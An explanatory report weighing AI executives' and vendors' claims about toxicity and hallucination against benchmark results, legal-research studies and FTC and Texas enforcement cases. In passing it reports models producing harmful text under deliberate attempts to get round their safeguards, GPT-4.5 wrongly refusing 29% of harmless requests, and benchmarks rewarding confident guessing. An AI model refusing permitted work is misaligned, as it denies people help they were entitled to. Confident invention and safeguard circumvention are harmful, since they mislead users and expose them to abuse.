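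Since then, the main tests have moved from toxicity to safety more broadly. One of them, AILuminate, released by the industry consortium MLCommons in December 2024, covers 12 kinds of hazard, including hate, violent crime and self-harm. insideHPC's *MLCommons Launches LLM Safety Benchmark* (2024) reports that the consortium describes the test as independent and says AI researchers and industry experts designed it together. This makes it more independent than a company's own figures, but less independent than a test with no industry involvement.

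AILuminate grades run from Poor to Excellent. According to MLCommons' *Benchmark for general-purpose AI chat model*, they depend on the percentage of a model's responses that break the benchmark's rules, and generally on how that percentage compares with the results of reference models. A grade of Good therefore means that a model did well compared with other models, but does not guarantee a particular failure rate.

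By this measure, several leading models earned Good or Very Good in standard use, but every model tested did worse against deliberate attempts to get round its safeguards, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*. MLCommons, which has now benchmarked 109 models, draws the same distinction in *The Widening Gap Between AI Safety and AI Security*. *DecodingTrust* found this split in 2023, so it has persisted through several generations of models.

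OpenAI's own tests also show a gap between easy and hard requests. The 2025 *GPT-4.5 System Card* reports that 99% of GPT-4.5's responses to a standard set of forbidden requests were not unsafe, compared with 85% on a more challenging set. The model also wrongly refused 29% of the harmless requests in the standard test. These figures cover all kinds of forbidden content.

None of these newer results is a toxicity rate comparable to GPT-3's 31%. They are consistent with the view that abusive output is now rare when people use a leading model normally, but they do not show that this is true of every product. xAI's chatbot Grok posted antisemitic messages publicly as late as July 2025.

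### How far Suleyman and Altman were right

Suleyman was right that the pessimists had been wrong about toxicity, but his explanation is weaker. *DecodingTrust* tested GPT-3 in three sizes, from about 300 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) to 175 billion. On non-toxic prompts, the smallest version produced toxic text at least once 30% of the time, the middle one 26% and the largest 31%, so size alone made no visible difference. GPT-3.5, which has the same number of parameters as the largest GPT-3 according to *DecodingTrust*, did so 1.2% of the time. Nearly all of the improvement therefore came without any growth in size, and training with human feedback is the most likely cause.

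Suleyman said that developers can align larger models better, not that these models behave well by themselves. The evidence from GPT-4, which is considerably larger than GPT-3.5, is mixed. It did slightly better than GPT-3.5 on non-toxic prompts, no better on the original toxic ones, and worse under misleading instructions. The two models differ in more than size, so the comparison is not conclusive. It does suggest that anyone who writes the instructions, including people who want abusive text, can get the "extremely nuanced and precise behaviours" that Suleyman admired in larger models.

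His claim had weaker support for "biased" than for "toxic". InstructGPT had not improved on bias tests, and GPT-4's answers about stereotypes varied from group to group.

Suleyman made a much stronger claim about his own company's chatbot, Pi, which he said was not susceptible to "any of the jailbreaks or prompt hacks". He cited no independent test of that claim and only invited listeners to send him counter-examples. Neither NewsGuard's three tests in 2023 nor *DecodingTrust* included Pi.

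Altman's statement holds up better, partly because he claimed less. GPT-4 behaved acceptably in ordinary use, and "not perfectly well" was a fair description of a model that still produced toxic text on almost a third of the hardest prompts. His claim was also easier to defend because the complaint he was answering had not been true even of GPT-3. He was speaking for OpenAI when he said "we're able to get it to follow a given set of values", but a year earlier *DecodingTrust* had shown that outsiders could also get GPT-4 to follow values they chose.

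## 2023 to 2026: hallucination is forecast to end, then said to have ended

Altman and Suleyman described progress that AI companies had already made on toxicity, but they made forecasts about hallucination, and each gave a date. Other executives gave their own dates over the next year and a half, and in February 2026 Huang spoke of the problem as over.

### Forecasts with a date

At a university in New Delhi in June 2023, Ganesh Bagler, a computer scientist who had worked for years on getting AI systems to invent South Asian recipes, told Altman that a hallucinated recipe was a serious problem. O'Brien (2023), in *Tech experts are starting to doubt that ChatGPT and A.I. ‘hallucinations’ will...*, quotes Altman's reply that he thought the industry would get the problem "to a much, much better place". He expected this to take "a year and a half, two years. Something like that", and said "we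 won't still talk about these" by then. He also said that he probably trusted ChatGPT's answers less than anybody else on Earth.

Altman set no threshold for "much, much better", so almost any progress would count. His prediction that people would no longer be talking about hallucination is easier to check. The date he gave falls between about December 2024 and June 2025.

The same month, Suleyman wrote on X that hallucinations would be "largely eliminated by 2025". According to Crovitz's *AI gets accurate*, Gary Marcus, a scientist and author who writes about AI, offered to bet Suleyman $25,000, then reported that Suleyman had defined "largely eliminated" as a model that still gets things wrong 20% of the time. Only Marcus's account of that definition is available. If he was right, Suleyman gave a threshold, which few forecasters do, but it was surprisingly loose, since few readers would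 take "largely eliminated" to allow one error in five. The definition also didn't specify which questions the model would face or whether it could decline them.

GPT-4 and Bard failed NewsGuard's hoax tests badly that year, but its co-chief executive, Gordon Crovitz, predicted that models would begin to stop making things up in 2024. He reasoned that AI companies earn money by licensing their models to businesses and governments that insist on accuracy. NewsGuard also had a financial interest, because it licenses its ratings and its list of false stories to Microsoft for use in a chatbot.

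Some executives were more cautious. Daniela Amodei, president of Anthropic, told O'Brien that she didn't think any model was free of hallucination. She said models predict the next word, so "there will be some rate at which the model does that inaccurately". Shane Orlick, president of the AI writing company Jasper, doubted the problem would ever disappear but expected steady improvement. Neither gave a date, and later evidence has not contradicted either view.

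Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, went further and said, "This isn't fixable." She accepted that developers could make models right more often, but expected the remaining errors to be mostly about obscure matters, where readers are less likely to notice them.

The shortest deadline came from Raza Habib, chief executive of Humanloop, a London start-up that worked on training methods for language models. Habib said he was optimistic and, when pressed for a date at a conference in April 2024, answered "Within a year" (Royle, 2024, *AI hallucinations will be solvable within a year, ex-Google AI researcher says*).

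Habib's technical reason was that models are surprisingly well calibrated before training with human feedback, and that this training then spoils the calibration. A model is well calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right, so that about 70% of the answers it gives with 70% confidence are correct. On this view, a model already has usable information about which of its answers are likely to be wrong, and developers only have to preserve it. He added that models could be useful without a complete solution, since designers can build products that tolerate errors.

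Huang was much less optimistic in November 2024. In an interview at the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology, he said that users still had to decide whether an answer was hallucinated, and that the industry had to reach a point where "the answer that you get, you largely trust". Tom's Hardware's *Jensen says solving AI hallucination problems is 'several years away'* quotes his estimate that "we're several years away from being able to do that". Huang, whose company sells computing hardware, said the industry had to keep increasing its computation in the meantime.

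### The deadlines arrive

Altman was wrong about the second half of his forecast, because people were still talking about hallucination in the middle of 2025. According to Salesforce, which sells AI agents to businesses, The New York Times reported in May that newer AI systems hallucinated more than older ones, with rates as high as 79% in some tests. In September, OpenAI itself published a research paper on why the problem persisted.

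He was closer on the first half, though a little early. On SimpleQA, wrong answers fell from 75% for o4-mini, which OpenAI released in April 2025, to 26% for gpt-5-thinking-mini, released that August, mainly because the newer model declined to answer more often. These figures come from OpenAI and are consistent with its claim that GPT-5 had "significantly fewer hallucinations".

Independent results for GPT-5 were much less favorable. In November 2025, Jackson and colleagues found that it gave more wrong answers than right ones on AA-Omniscience, as did all but three of the models they tested. This shows that GPT-5 still guessed a great deal, but not whether it guessed less than OpenAI's earlier models.

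The reported 20% threshold makes Suleyman's forecast easier to score, but the result depends almost entirely on the choice of test. One of the most favourable tests comes from Vectara, which publishes a leaderboard of hallucination rates. The test gives a model a document to summarise and checks whether the document supports the summary, so the model does not need to remember any facts. In October 2025, Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash ranked second on this leaderboard with a rate of 0.7%, behind a specialised model from AntGroup at 0.6%, according to The Day After AI's *Gemini 2.0 Flash Hits 0.7% Hallucination Rate*.

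The European Broadcasting Union, an association of public broadcasters, tested AI assistants on the news. The chart-publishing site Voronoi reports that they misrepresented news content in 45% of the evaluated cases, across languages and regions. Misrepresentation includes errors other than hallucination, such as leaving out context or crediting the wrong outlet, so the share of answers with an invented fact may be considerably lower.

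| Test | System from 2025 or earlier | Where the facts come from | Failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vectara's leaderboard | Gemini 2.0 Flash | Document supplied | 0.7% |
| SimpleQA | GPT-5, reasoning version | Web search | At most 4.9% |
| SimpleQA | gpt-5-thinking-mini | Memory | 26% |
| AA-Omniscience | Grok 4 | Memory | 39% |
| Broadcasters' study | Several AI assistants | News questions | 45% (misrepresentation) |
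| AA-Omniscience | GPT-5, high reasoning setting | Memory | 49% |

Suleyman could cite the first two rows as support, and Marcus could cite the other four. Even a result below 20% means little unless we know how often the model declined to answer. Llama-3.1-8B, for example, meets the threshold on *HalluLens* only because it declines most of the questions. The fairest reading is that by the end of 2025 the best systems met Suleyman's reported threshold on short, well-documented questions when they were given the right material. They missed it by a wide margin on specialist questions they had to answer from memory.

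Habib's one-year deadline passed in April 2025, the month OpenAI released o4-mini. That model answered three-quarters of the questions wrongly and declined to answer one in a hundred, which is the kind of poor calibration he had expected developers to fix. He was wrong about the deadline, but his reasoning about calibration looks better in light of results from 2026.

### Do models hallucinate less than people?

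At a company event in May 2025, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, compared models with people. He said that "it really depends on how you measure it", but he suspected that "AI models probably hallucinate less than humans", though "in more surprising ways". The headline of Business Today's *Anthropic CEO says AI hallucinates less than humans now* (2025) mentioned "a catch" but left out "suspect" and "probably".

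Business Today reports that Amodei cited internal tests in which models such as Claude 3.5 beat people on structured factual quizzes. The article does not name the quizzes or say who the people were, how many took part, or what either side scored, so an outsider can't repeat the comparison or judge whether it was fair.

He qualified his claim. According to Business Today, he said that models still make mistakes on open-ended tasks and that the field has no standard definition of hallucination. The magazine also noted that Claude had recently produced a false citation in one of Anthropic's court filings, and that the company's lawyers had to apologise.

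A good test would give people and models the same questions, let both say "I don't know", and record how confident they were. Confidence matters because Amodei defined hallucination as "confidently saying something that's wrong". A person who says "possibly 1987, but I'd have to check" has not hallucinated by this definition, even if the year is wrong.

GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 very hard science questions, meets only the first of these conditions. *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a results page that also describes other tests, reports that experts with doctorates got 65% right, while skilled people from other fields got 34% even with web access. Each question has four options, so guessing would score 25%. Leading models now do far better than the experts, which supports the view that models make fewer errors than people on some factual tests.

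A multiple-choice test doesn't support a claim about hallucination. It pushes test-takers to pick an answer, so it can't separate a confident false belief from a guess. It also gives them no chance to invent a court case or a source, which is the behaviour that worries most users.

People may well do better than models when the right response is to admit ignorance. AA-Omniscience has no human comparison group, but most people would probably answer very few of its specialist questions correctly and say "I don't know" to nearly all the rest. GPT-5 got 39% right and 49% wrong, so it would give far more correct answers than such a person, but also far more false ones. Amodei's suspicion could therefore be correct for quizzes on familiar facts and wrong for questions near the limits of a model's knowledge. The evidence he cited supports it only as a suspicion, which is how he presented it.

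### Why models guess

OpenAI's September 2025 paper *Why Language Models Hallucinate* traces hallucination to two stages of a model's development. Three OpenAI researchers and one from the Georgia Institute of Technology wrote it.

A model first learns to imitate a huge body of text. To produce only true statements, it would have to tell true statements from false ones, and for many facts it can't. Suppose the training text never mentions a little-known person's birthday. No pattern in the text favours one date over another, but the model has learned that a date usually follows a question about a birthday, so it supplies one. The paper treats this as an error in binary classification, which means sorting items into two groups, here "true" and "false". If a model can't sort the statements, ordinary statistical pressure will lead it to write some false ones.

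Later training could teach the model to admit that it doesn't know. The paper argues that this happens too rarely because most benchmarks give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know", so guessing can raise a score but never lower it. A model that is 25% sure of its answer to each of 100 questions will on average gain 25 points and make 75 false statements by guessing, while an otherwise identical model that admits it doesn't know will score zero.

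Models have less incentive to guess if wrong answers lose points. If a right answer earns one point and a wrong answer loses *k* points, a model that is right with probability *p* expects *p* − *k*(1 − *p*) points from a guess. This is above zero only if *p* is greater than *k*/(1 + *k*), which is 50% for a one-point penalty and 75% for a three-point penalty. The paper recommends changing the scoring of the leading benchmarks in this direction and argues that adding more hallucination tests won't be enough.

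*On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) describes a similar incentive in training with human feedback. Raters often prefer a fluent, confident answer to a hesitant one, so the reward model trained on their preferences favors confidence, and the language model learns to sound sure. This is close to Habib's diagnosis. The paper adds that the problem gets worse when one language model grades another.

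Sources disagree about how far these arguments rule out a complete cure. The Decoder wrote in its article on Huang that even OpenAI had admitted hallucinations would probably never go away. OpenAI's web page on the research says they are not inevitable, because a model can decline to answer when it is uncertain. Both statements make sense if one distinguishes answering every question from avoiding made-up answers. No model will be able to answer everything, but one that always detected when it lacked an answer could decline instead of hallucinating. Changing the scores would give developers a reason to build such a model, but it would not supply the missing facts or guarantee that a model can detect when it lacks them.

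*The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026), a paper about a questionnaire for rating how reliable models seem to users, summarises a 2024 proof by Xu and colleagues that no language model can be free of hallucination on all inputs. Such proofs usually list every possible model and then define a set of correct answers that differs from the first model's answer to the first question, the second model's answer to the second question, and so on, so that every model gets at least one question wrong.

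This would refute anyone who promised a model never wrong about anything. It is much weaker evidence against Suleyman or Altman, because it doesn't show how often a model will fail on questions people actually ask. Xu and colleagues also define hallucination as any mismatch between the model's output and the correct one. By that definition, "I don't know" is a failure whenever a correct answer exists, while OpenAI would count it as a success.

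OpenAI's argument is also convenient for OpenAI, since it puts much of the blame on other people's benchmarks. Companies decide what to reward in training, and they could accept a lower leaderboard rank to get a more honest model. Several developers sharply reduced guessing in 2026, so the old scoring rules cannot have made that impossible.

At least one prominent leaderboard now partly follows the paper's advice. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* gives AA-Omniscience 15% of the weight in the firm's main index, with 10% for accuracy and 5% for a low hallucination rate. For example, suppose a model gets 60 of 100 questions right and 20 wrong, and declines 20. If it guesses at one more question, a right answer adds about 0.036 points to its index score and a wrong one subtracts 0.125. Guessing therefore raises its expected score only if the guess is more than about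 78% likely to be right. But most of the rest of the index measures completed tasks or correct answers, so a model still gains little there by declining.

### AA-Omniscience from 2025 to late 2026

Artificial Analysis has run AA-Omniscience on each new generation of models, which makes it useful for tracking hallucination over time. The original version had 6,000 questions on 42 topics in business, law, health, science, software and the humanities. Jackson and colleagues had an AI agent write the questions from academic and industry sources. Models answer in their own words, without web search or other tools.

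In October 2026 Artificial Analysis removed questions that had become too easy, which left 3,000. Some of these are public, so a developer could train a model on them. But across 86 models, the average difference between scores on the private and public questions was only 0.2 points, so there is little sign that this has happened.

The firm's hallucination rate covers only the questions that a model did not get right. Multiplying it by the share of such questions gives the share of all questions that the model got wrong. The firm's net score is the percentage right minus the percentage wrong, so subtracting it from the percentage right also gives the percentage wrong. A model with 68% right and a net score of 46 got 22% wrong.

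The table shows the results of these calculations for models from the past year. "Neither" covers questions that a model declined or answered only in part. Rates marked "about" come from rounded figures and could be off by three or four points.

| Model | Date | Right | Wrong | Neither | Firm's rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (OpenAI) | Nov 2025 | 39% | 49% | 12% | 81% |
| Grok 4 (xAI) | Nov 2025 | 39% | 39% | 22% | 64% |
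| Gemini 3 Pro (Google) | Mar 2026 | 56% | 40% | 4% | about 91% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (Google) | Mar 2026 | 55% | 22% | 23% | about 49% |
| GPT-5.5 (OpenAI) | Apr 2026 | 57% | 37% | 6% | about 86% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 (Anthropic) | Sep 2026 | 67% | 24% | 9% | about 73% |
| Claude Fable 5.1, new question set | Nov 2026 | 68% | 22% | 10% | about 69% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon (Google), new question set | Nov 2026 | about 59% | about 5% | about 37% | 11% |

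The March figures from Artificial Analysis are the closest in time to Huang's claim that AI was "no longer hallucinating". Gemini 3 Pro, which then had the highest accuracy of any model, got 40% of the questions wrong. Gemini 3.1 Pro answered about as many questions correctly but gave just over half as many wrong answers, because it left questions unanswered much more often.

Whether hallucination in OpenAI's models got better or worse between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5 depends on the measure. Artificial Analysis's hallucination rate, which is how often a model guesses when it can't answer a question, rose from 81% to about 86%, as measured in April. But the share of all questions answered wrongly fell from 49% to 37%, because GPT-5.5 answered many more questions correctly.

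The rate rose again to 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol and then fell to 51% for GPT-6 Astra, which Artificial Analysis (2026) tested in September. The firm wrote that Astra "hallucinates half as much" as its predecessor, and wrong answers also fell by about half as a share of all questions. Accuracy rose by four points, so if Sol got 55% right, wrong answers would have fallen from about 41% of all questions to about 21%. Other plausible starting points give nearly the same reduction. This independent test confirms a large improvement with no loss of knowledge.

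Google's Gemini 4 models guess even less. When Gemini 4 Carbon gives a full answer, it is wrong about 7% of the time, compared with roughly 24% for Claude Fable 5.1. But Carbon leaves more than a third of the questions without a full answer. Out of every 100 questions, Fable gets about 9 more right than Carbon and about 17 more wrong. A researcher who checks everything might prefer Fable, while someone who acts on answers without checking would be safer with Carbon.

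Gemini 4 Argon had the lowest rate on the November list, 4%, so it must have got fewer than 4% of all questions wrong. Its net score was not among the top three, so it must have answered at most about 48% correctly and left about half without a full answer. This is the calibration Habib had in mind, or something close to it, and it came about a year and a half after his deadline.

A low hallucination rate does not by itself make a model good. In September MiniCPM5-1B had the lowest rate, 1%, but it is a very small model that probably could not answer many of the questions correctly. Jackson and colleagues think models with less knowledge can be useful if they seldom guess, because software can send the questions they decline to a search engine or another tool.

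Even a careful testing firm's figures need checking. The March page gave Claude 4.1 Opus a hallucination rate of 0%, which was almost certainly an error or a missing value. A model that gave no wrong answers would have a net score equal to its accuracy, and Jackson and colleagues had given this model a net score of 4.8. It would therefore have answered fewer than 5% of the questions correctly, which contradicts their description of it as unusually knowledgeable.

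### "No longer hallucinating" in ordinary use

Voronoi wrote that Artificial Analysis's results show what users encounter in "real-world deployments". This is misleading, because the test uses hard questions and allows no search, while many products now search the web before answering. In *HalluHard*, search halved Claude Opus 4.5's hallucination rate.

One limit of search is that a model must know enough to look for the right thing. Jackson and colleagues give the example of a question about "MCP", which in software usually means Model Context Protocol. A model that takes it to mean "Multi Client Persistence" will search for the wrong term and may return a well-sourced answer about the wrong subject.

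AI systems still made everyday errors when Huang spoke. Eleven days after his interview, Jim Cramer complained that Google's Gemini had placed him in Rockport, Massachusetts, and called him an unofficial spokesperson for the town. Cramer is from Philadelphia and said he had never been to Rockport. According to Mishra, he expected the gap in reliability to close, "but not this year, or maybe next".

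Huang's two statements are also hard to reconcile. In November 2024 he thought that answers people could "largely trust" were several years away. Fifteen months later he said that AI was no longer hallucinating, which is a higher standard. Models did improve in between, but the March results don't justify so large a change of view. He may have meant only that errors had become rare in everyday use, which the results can't refute because the questions are deliberately hard.

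The Decoder suggested an indirect test of the literal claim. If models had stopped hallucinating, companies would have much less need for people to check the models' work, and legal advice or program code could go straight to the customer. The test is imperfect, because a company may keep human reviewers to catch other mistakes or take legal responsibility. But some consultancies did publish AI-written material without adequate checks, with poor results.

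*AI幻覺問題真的解決了嗎* ("Has the AI hallucination problem really been solved?"; 張, 2026) collects several such cases. Deloitte Australia repaid money to a government client after a report it had prepared with GPT-4o turned out to contain invented court rulings and references. The detection company GPTZero examined a KPMG report on AI agents and found that only 5 of its 45 citations pointed correctly to their sources. KPMG withdrew the report. These cases can't be used to estimate a failure rate, because reports with sound references don't make the news. The cases show human carelessness as well as model errors.

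A figure in the same article favours a milder version of Huang's claim. ChatSee.ai analysed more than 10,000 failures of AI systems in businesses and attributed fewer than 10% to hallucination, compared with 31.1% to breakdowns in carrying out tasks or in handing problems to a person. Hallucination may have become a smaller part of what goes wrong for business users. But the figure is a share of failures, not of answers, so it would also fall if hallucination stayed as common and companies gave their AI systems more complicated jobs that fail in other ways.

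## 2024 and 2025: researchers and regulators test sellers' exact promises

Altman gave no threshold for "much, much better", and Huang named no model when he said AI was "no longer hallucinating". Advertisements are easier to test when a company promises a specific figure for a product, such as "98 percent" accuracy or "zero" bias, because a tester can buy the product and check. US laws against deceptive advertising also cover such promises, and a regulator can ask the seller for its evidence. The companies in the cases below sell specialised products to law firms, hospitals and other customers. None of them is a leading AI laboratory, so their promises are not evidence about the heads of those laboratories.

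### "Hallucination-free" legal research

After a New York lawyer faced sanctions in 2023 for citing cases that ChatGPT had made up, lawyers wanted tools that would not invent cases. Sellers offered retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). The software searches a legal database for relevant documents and passes them to a language model with the user's question, so the model need not rely on memory.

LexisNexis advertised that Lexis+ AI "delivers 100% hallucination-free linked legal citations". Thomson Reuters, which owns the rival database Westlaw, said it avoids hallucinations "by relying on the trusted content within Westlaw". Casetext, which Thomson Reuters bought for $650 million, said its assistant CoCounsel "does not make up facts, or 'hallucinate'".

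Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2024), in *Hallucination-Free?*, tested products from the first two companies on 202 legal questions. The researchers, from Stanford and Yale, registered the questions publicly in advance, so they could not pick questions the tools had got wrong. Eighty were general research questions, some from bar exam preparation, and 70 concerned recent changes in the law or differences between courts. Thirty asked for simple facts, such as who wrote an opinion, and 22 contained a false premise.

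Legally trained graders first marked each answer correct, incorrect or a refusal. A single false statement made an answer incorrect. The graders then checked the citations in the correct answers. For example, an answer might rightly say that the US constitution protects same-sex marriage. It was accurate if it cited the case that established the right, incomplete if it cited nothing, and "misgrounded" if it cited *Miranda v. Arizona*, which is about police questioning. The researchers also classed refusals as incomplete, and they counted both incorrect and misgrounded answers as hallucinations. A second grader checked 48 answers without seeing the first grade and agreed on 85.4% of them.

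The last column of the table divides the hallucinated answers by all answers that were not incomplete.

| Tool | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucinated | Hallucinated, of complete answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 65% | 18% | 17% | about 21% |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 42% | 25% | 33% | about 44% |
| Ask Practical Law AI (Thomson Reuters) | about 20% | 62% | about 17% | about 45% |

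The researchers also tested GPT-4 without a database. It hallucinated more often than all three legal tools, so its rate was above a third of all questions. RAG therefore helped, but partly because the legal tools answered fewer questions. Magesh and colleagues found that direct answers from the two Thomson Reuters tools were not significantly more trustworthy than GPT-4's.

### What the sellers had actually promised

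These results don't quite refute LexisNexis. In one exchange, a user asked Lexis+ AI for notable opinions by Judge Luther A. Wilgarten, who never existed. The tool credited him with a real case that another judge had decided, and gave its citation. That citation is hallucination-free in LexisNexis's sense because the case exists. Jeffrey Pfeifer, the company's chief product officer, told LawNext that "linked" means the user can open the source through a hyperlink (*Stanford Will Augment Its Study Finding That AI Legal Research Tools Hallucinate*, 2024). He also said that the company's own analysis showed a much lower rate of hallucination, and that the researchers had taken "a wider position" on what counts as a hallucination.

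Magesh and colleagues replied that by this standard a tool could cite *Brown v. Board of Education* in answer to every question and still pass. They also mentioned a report that in 2024 Lexis+ AI had cited cases dated 2025, which would violate even the narrow promise. Their own test mostly did not contradict that promise, but it showed that the promise was much less useful to a lawyer than "100% hallucination-free" suggests.

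Thomson Reuters had a similar but weaker defense. Mike Dahn, head of product management for Westlaw, had said on LawNext's podcast that RAG "dramatically reduces hallucinations to nearly zero". His next sentence was about made-up case names and statutes, and most of Westlaw's errors in the study were of another kind. For example, one answer gave the opposite of the Supreme Court's actual decision in *Robers v. U.S.* But Westlaw also described a paragraph of the federal bankruptcy rules that does not exist. Another Thomson Reuters executive had defined hallucinations as "responses that sound plausible but are completely false", and the *Robers* error fits that definition.

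The researchers traced 61% of Westlaw's hallucinations at least partly to faulty reasoning and 20% to a poor search. The software often found useful documents that the model then misread, a problem that better searching alone would not have fixed.

### The dispute over the wrong product

The first version of the study, in May 2024, did not include Westlaw AI-Assisted Research. Thomson Reuters had turned down three requests for access, so the researchers tested Ask Practical Law AI, which searches only a collection of guides and checklists. LawNext objected that Dahn's "nearly zero" referred to the product the researchers had not tested. Ask Practical Law AI had accepted the false premise that Justice Ginsburg dissented in the same-sex marriage case. When Greg Lambert, who manages knowledge services at a law firm, put the same question to the Westlaw tool, its answer corrected the error.

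Thomson Reuters said that Practical Law was not intended for this kind of research. That was a fair complaint about the comparison, but the company had refused access to the right product. LexisNexis used the result to advertise against Thomson Reuters in *Stanford Study Finds Lexis+ AI Provides Accurate Responses*.

Thomson Reuters then gave the researchers access, and they ran the questions on the Westlaw tool in late May. The tool was accurate about twice as often as Ask Practical Law AI, but also hallucinated about twice as often. Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2025) kept these figures in the peer-reviewed version.

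In a reply that Thomson Reuters published, Dahn said internal tests had shown about 90% accuracy on the questions customers actually ask. Two lawyers had graded each answer, and a more senior lawyer had settled disagreements. He suggested that the study included types of questions that customers rarely or never ask the tool.

The researchers deliberately chose hard questions and did not offer their rates as an estimate for everyday use. But unusual questions don't explain the gap well. Across the tools, accuracy was highest on the false-premise questions, probably the oddest type, and lower on those closest to a lawyer's daily work. By the company's own figure, about one answer in ten was also inaccurate, which is compatible with "nearly zero" hallucinations only if "hallucinations" means little more than invented sources.

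Answer length is a better explanation for Westlaw's higher hallucination rate. Westlaw's answers averaged 350 words and Lexis+ AI's 219, which left more room for false statements in Westlaw's. If each word carried the same risk as in Lexis+ AI's answers, answers as long as Westlaw's would contain a hallucination about 26% of the time. Length could therefore explain roughly half of the gap between the two products.

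In August 2024, Dahn proposed in *How Harmful Are Errors in AI Research Results?* that people say "errors" instead of "hallucinations", because many define "hallucinations" narrowly. This was sensible, since Thomson Reuters would have struggled to advertise that its product avoids errors when the product's home page warned that it could "occasionally produce inaccuracies".

Both companies have since released new products, and LLRX's *"Hallucinations" by West & Lexis AI?* (2026) warns against applying the 2024 rates to them. There is little later evidence. *From Process to Evidence* (2026), a review of the research, found that the studies measure different tasks, so they can't show a trend. *Benchmarking Legal RAG* (2026) describes 16 cases in which Westlaw's AI wrongly reported that a state's law let employers make voluntary contributions to reduce their rates. The tool's answer for Virginia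 said that the statutes did not mention the relevant deadline, but still concluded that the rule existed.

In April 2026, a US appeals court found errors in a brief that a lawyer's staff had prepared with Westlaw's CoCounsel. The cited cases were real, but the brief contained false quotations and misleading arguments, according to the court's finding as quoted by LLRX. One brief can't establish an error rate, but it shows that confirming that cited cases exist is not enough to rule out other errors.

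### A severe hallucination rate for hospitals

Pieces Technologies, a Dallas company, sells software that summarises patients' records for doctors and nurses. It advertised a "severe hallucination rate" of less than 1 per 100,000 and, according to McDermott Will & Emery's *Texas AG's Landmark AI Settlement*, a "critical hallucination rate" of less than 0.001%, which is the same number. At least four major Texas hospitals used its products.

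Pieces' 2024 settlement with the Texas attorney general defines a hallucination as output that is "incorrect or misleading", according to Kelley Drye's *The Eyes of Texas are on AI*. The rate Pieces advertised covered only severe hallucinations. A company spokesperson told Healthcare Dive that Pieces' system picked summaries at random, and a second AI program compared them with the medical records and flagged any that might contain a severe hallucination. A physician then reviewed and corrected the flagged summaries, the spokesperson said.

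This method is reasonable for catching errors, but it can understate their rate because the physician saw only what the second program flagged. Any severe error the program missed would not have been counted. If it missed half of the severe errors, the true rate would be twice the measured one.

Establishing such a low rate also takes a lot of evidence. Even if it found no severe errors, Pieces would have needed to fully check about 300,000 summaries to be 95% confident that the rate was below 1 in 100,000. The company had enough summaries to do this. Fierce Healthcare's *Texas attorney general, Pieces Technologies settle allegations of inaccurate generative AI advertising* reports that it had produced more than 5.4 million. At the advertised rate, 5.4 million summaries would contain fewer than 54 severe errors.

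The Texas Attorney General called the figures Pieces advertised "likely inaccurate" and said they might have deceived hospitals, which is much weaker evidence than a measured error rate. Pieces admitted no wrongdoing and, according to Manatt's *Texas Attorney General Settles Deceptive Marketing Allegations Against Health Care AI Company*, paid no money. It agreed to disclose its products' accuracy and make sure hospital staff understood how far to rely on them. Legal Newsline's *AI company disputes AG Paxton's press release over agreement* covers the company's objections to the state's account. The case is better evidence that the advertised rate lacked adequate support than that the software was dangerous.

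### "Zero" bias and "98 percent" accuracy

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer-protection agency, accused IntelliVision Technologies in December 2024 of making "false, misleading or unsubstantiated" claims about its facial recognition software. A seller can break the rules by advertising a result it has no evidence for, so the agency does not have to measure the product and prove the claim false.

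IntelliVision had claimed that its software performed with "zero gender or racial bias". Any reliable difference in error rates between groups would refute that claim. It was already unlikely to be true, because NIST's 2019 tests had found such differences in most of the algorithms it examined. Biometric Update's *IntelliVision censured for misleading biometric accuracy and bias claims by FTC* reports that NIST's results also undermined IntelliVision's claims.

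The company also said it had trained the software on millions of faces. The FTC alleged that it had used images of about 100,000 people. Both numbers could be accurate if the company was counting pictures and the FTC was counting individuals. A buyer worried about bias needs the number of individuals, because extra pictures of one person add little information about how other people look.

In January 2025, the FTC finalized its order forbidding IntelliVision from misrepresenting how accurate its software is, including for people of different genders, ethnicities and skin tones. The order runs for 20 years, according to Faegre Drinker's *FTC Sends a Reminder to Facial Recognition Tech Companies* (2025).

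Unlike the other two cases, the FTC's case against Workado, announced in April 2025, includes an independent measurement. Workado sold a program that judges whether a person or an AI wrote a text, and advertised it as "98 percent" accurate. The FTC's complaint cites independent testing that found 53% accuracy on general-purpose text, compared with the 50% that guessing would score if half the texts were written by AI.

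The complaint also gives a possible reason for the large gap between the two figures. Workado said the model was trained on blogs, Wikipedia and essays, but Truth in Advertising's *2025 Deceptive Ad Trends* quotes the FTC's allegation that it was trained on abstracts of scholarly articles. Workado had not built the model and, according to the complaint, had never tested it on the marketing copy and other plain text its customers usually submitted. The 98% may have been right for academic writing, but the Federal Register (2025) records that Workado claimed this accuracy for all types of AI-generated text, which made the claim false.

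### Enforcement since 2025

The FTC later finalized the Workado order, which bars the company from advertising the accuracy of its detection products without "competent and reliable evidence." The agency brought the case after the change of government in January 2025, so the FTC continued to police claims about AI under the new administration.

The FTC did reverse one earlier case. Rytr sold an AI writing tool that could draft customer reviews, and in 2024 the FTC obtained an order banning the company from offering such a service. In December 2025 the agency cancelled the ban with Rytr's consent. Inside Privacy's *FTC Sets Aside Rytr Final Order* describes this as the first FTC action under a White House plan that told the agency to review past orders for undue burdens on AI innovation.

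The FTC had objected to Rytr's tool because customers could use it to write fake reviews, not because Rytr had made false claims of accuracy. In its *Order Reopening and Setting Aside Order*, the agency found that the complaint had identified no published false review and that the tool had legitimate uses. It repeated its chairman Andrew Ferguson's argument that the same reasoning would condemn the makers of pencils and printers. The FTC also wrote that companies that deceive consumers about what their AI can do "should be held accountable" and that it would continue to pursue them, so cases like Workado's remained possible as of December 2025. Parker Poe's *FTC Reopens and Vacates Prior Order Against AI Writing Tool Provider* (2025) likewise reads the reversal as a limit on cases that depend on speculation about customers' misuse.

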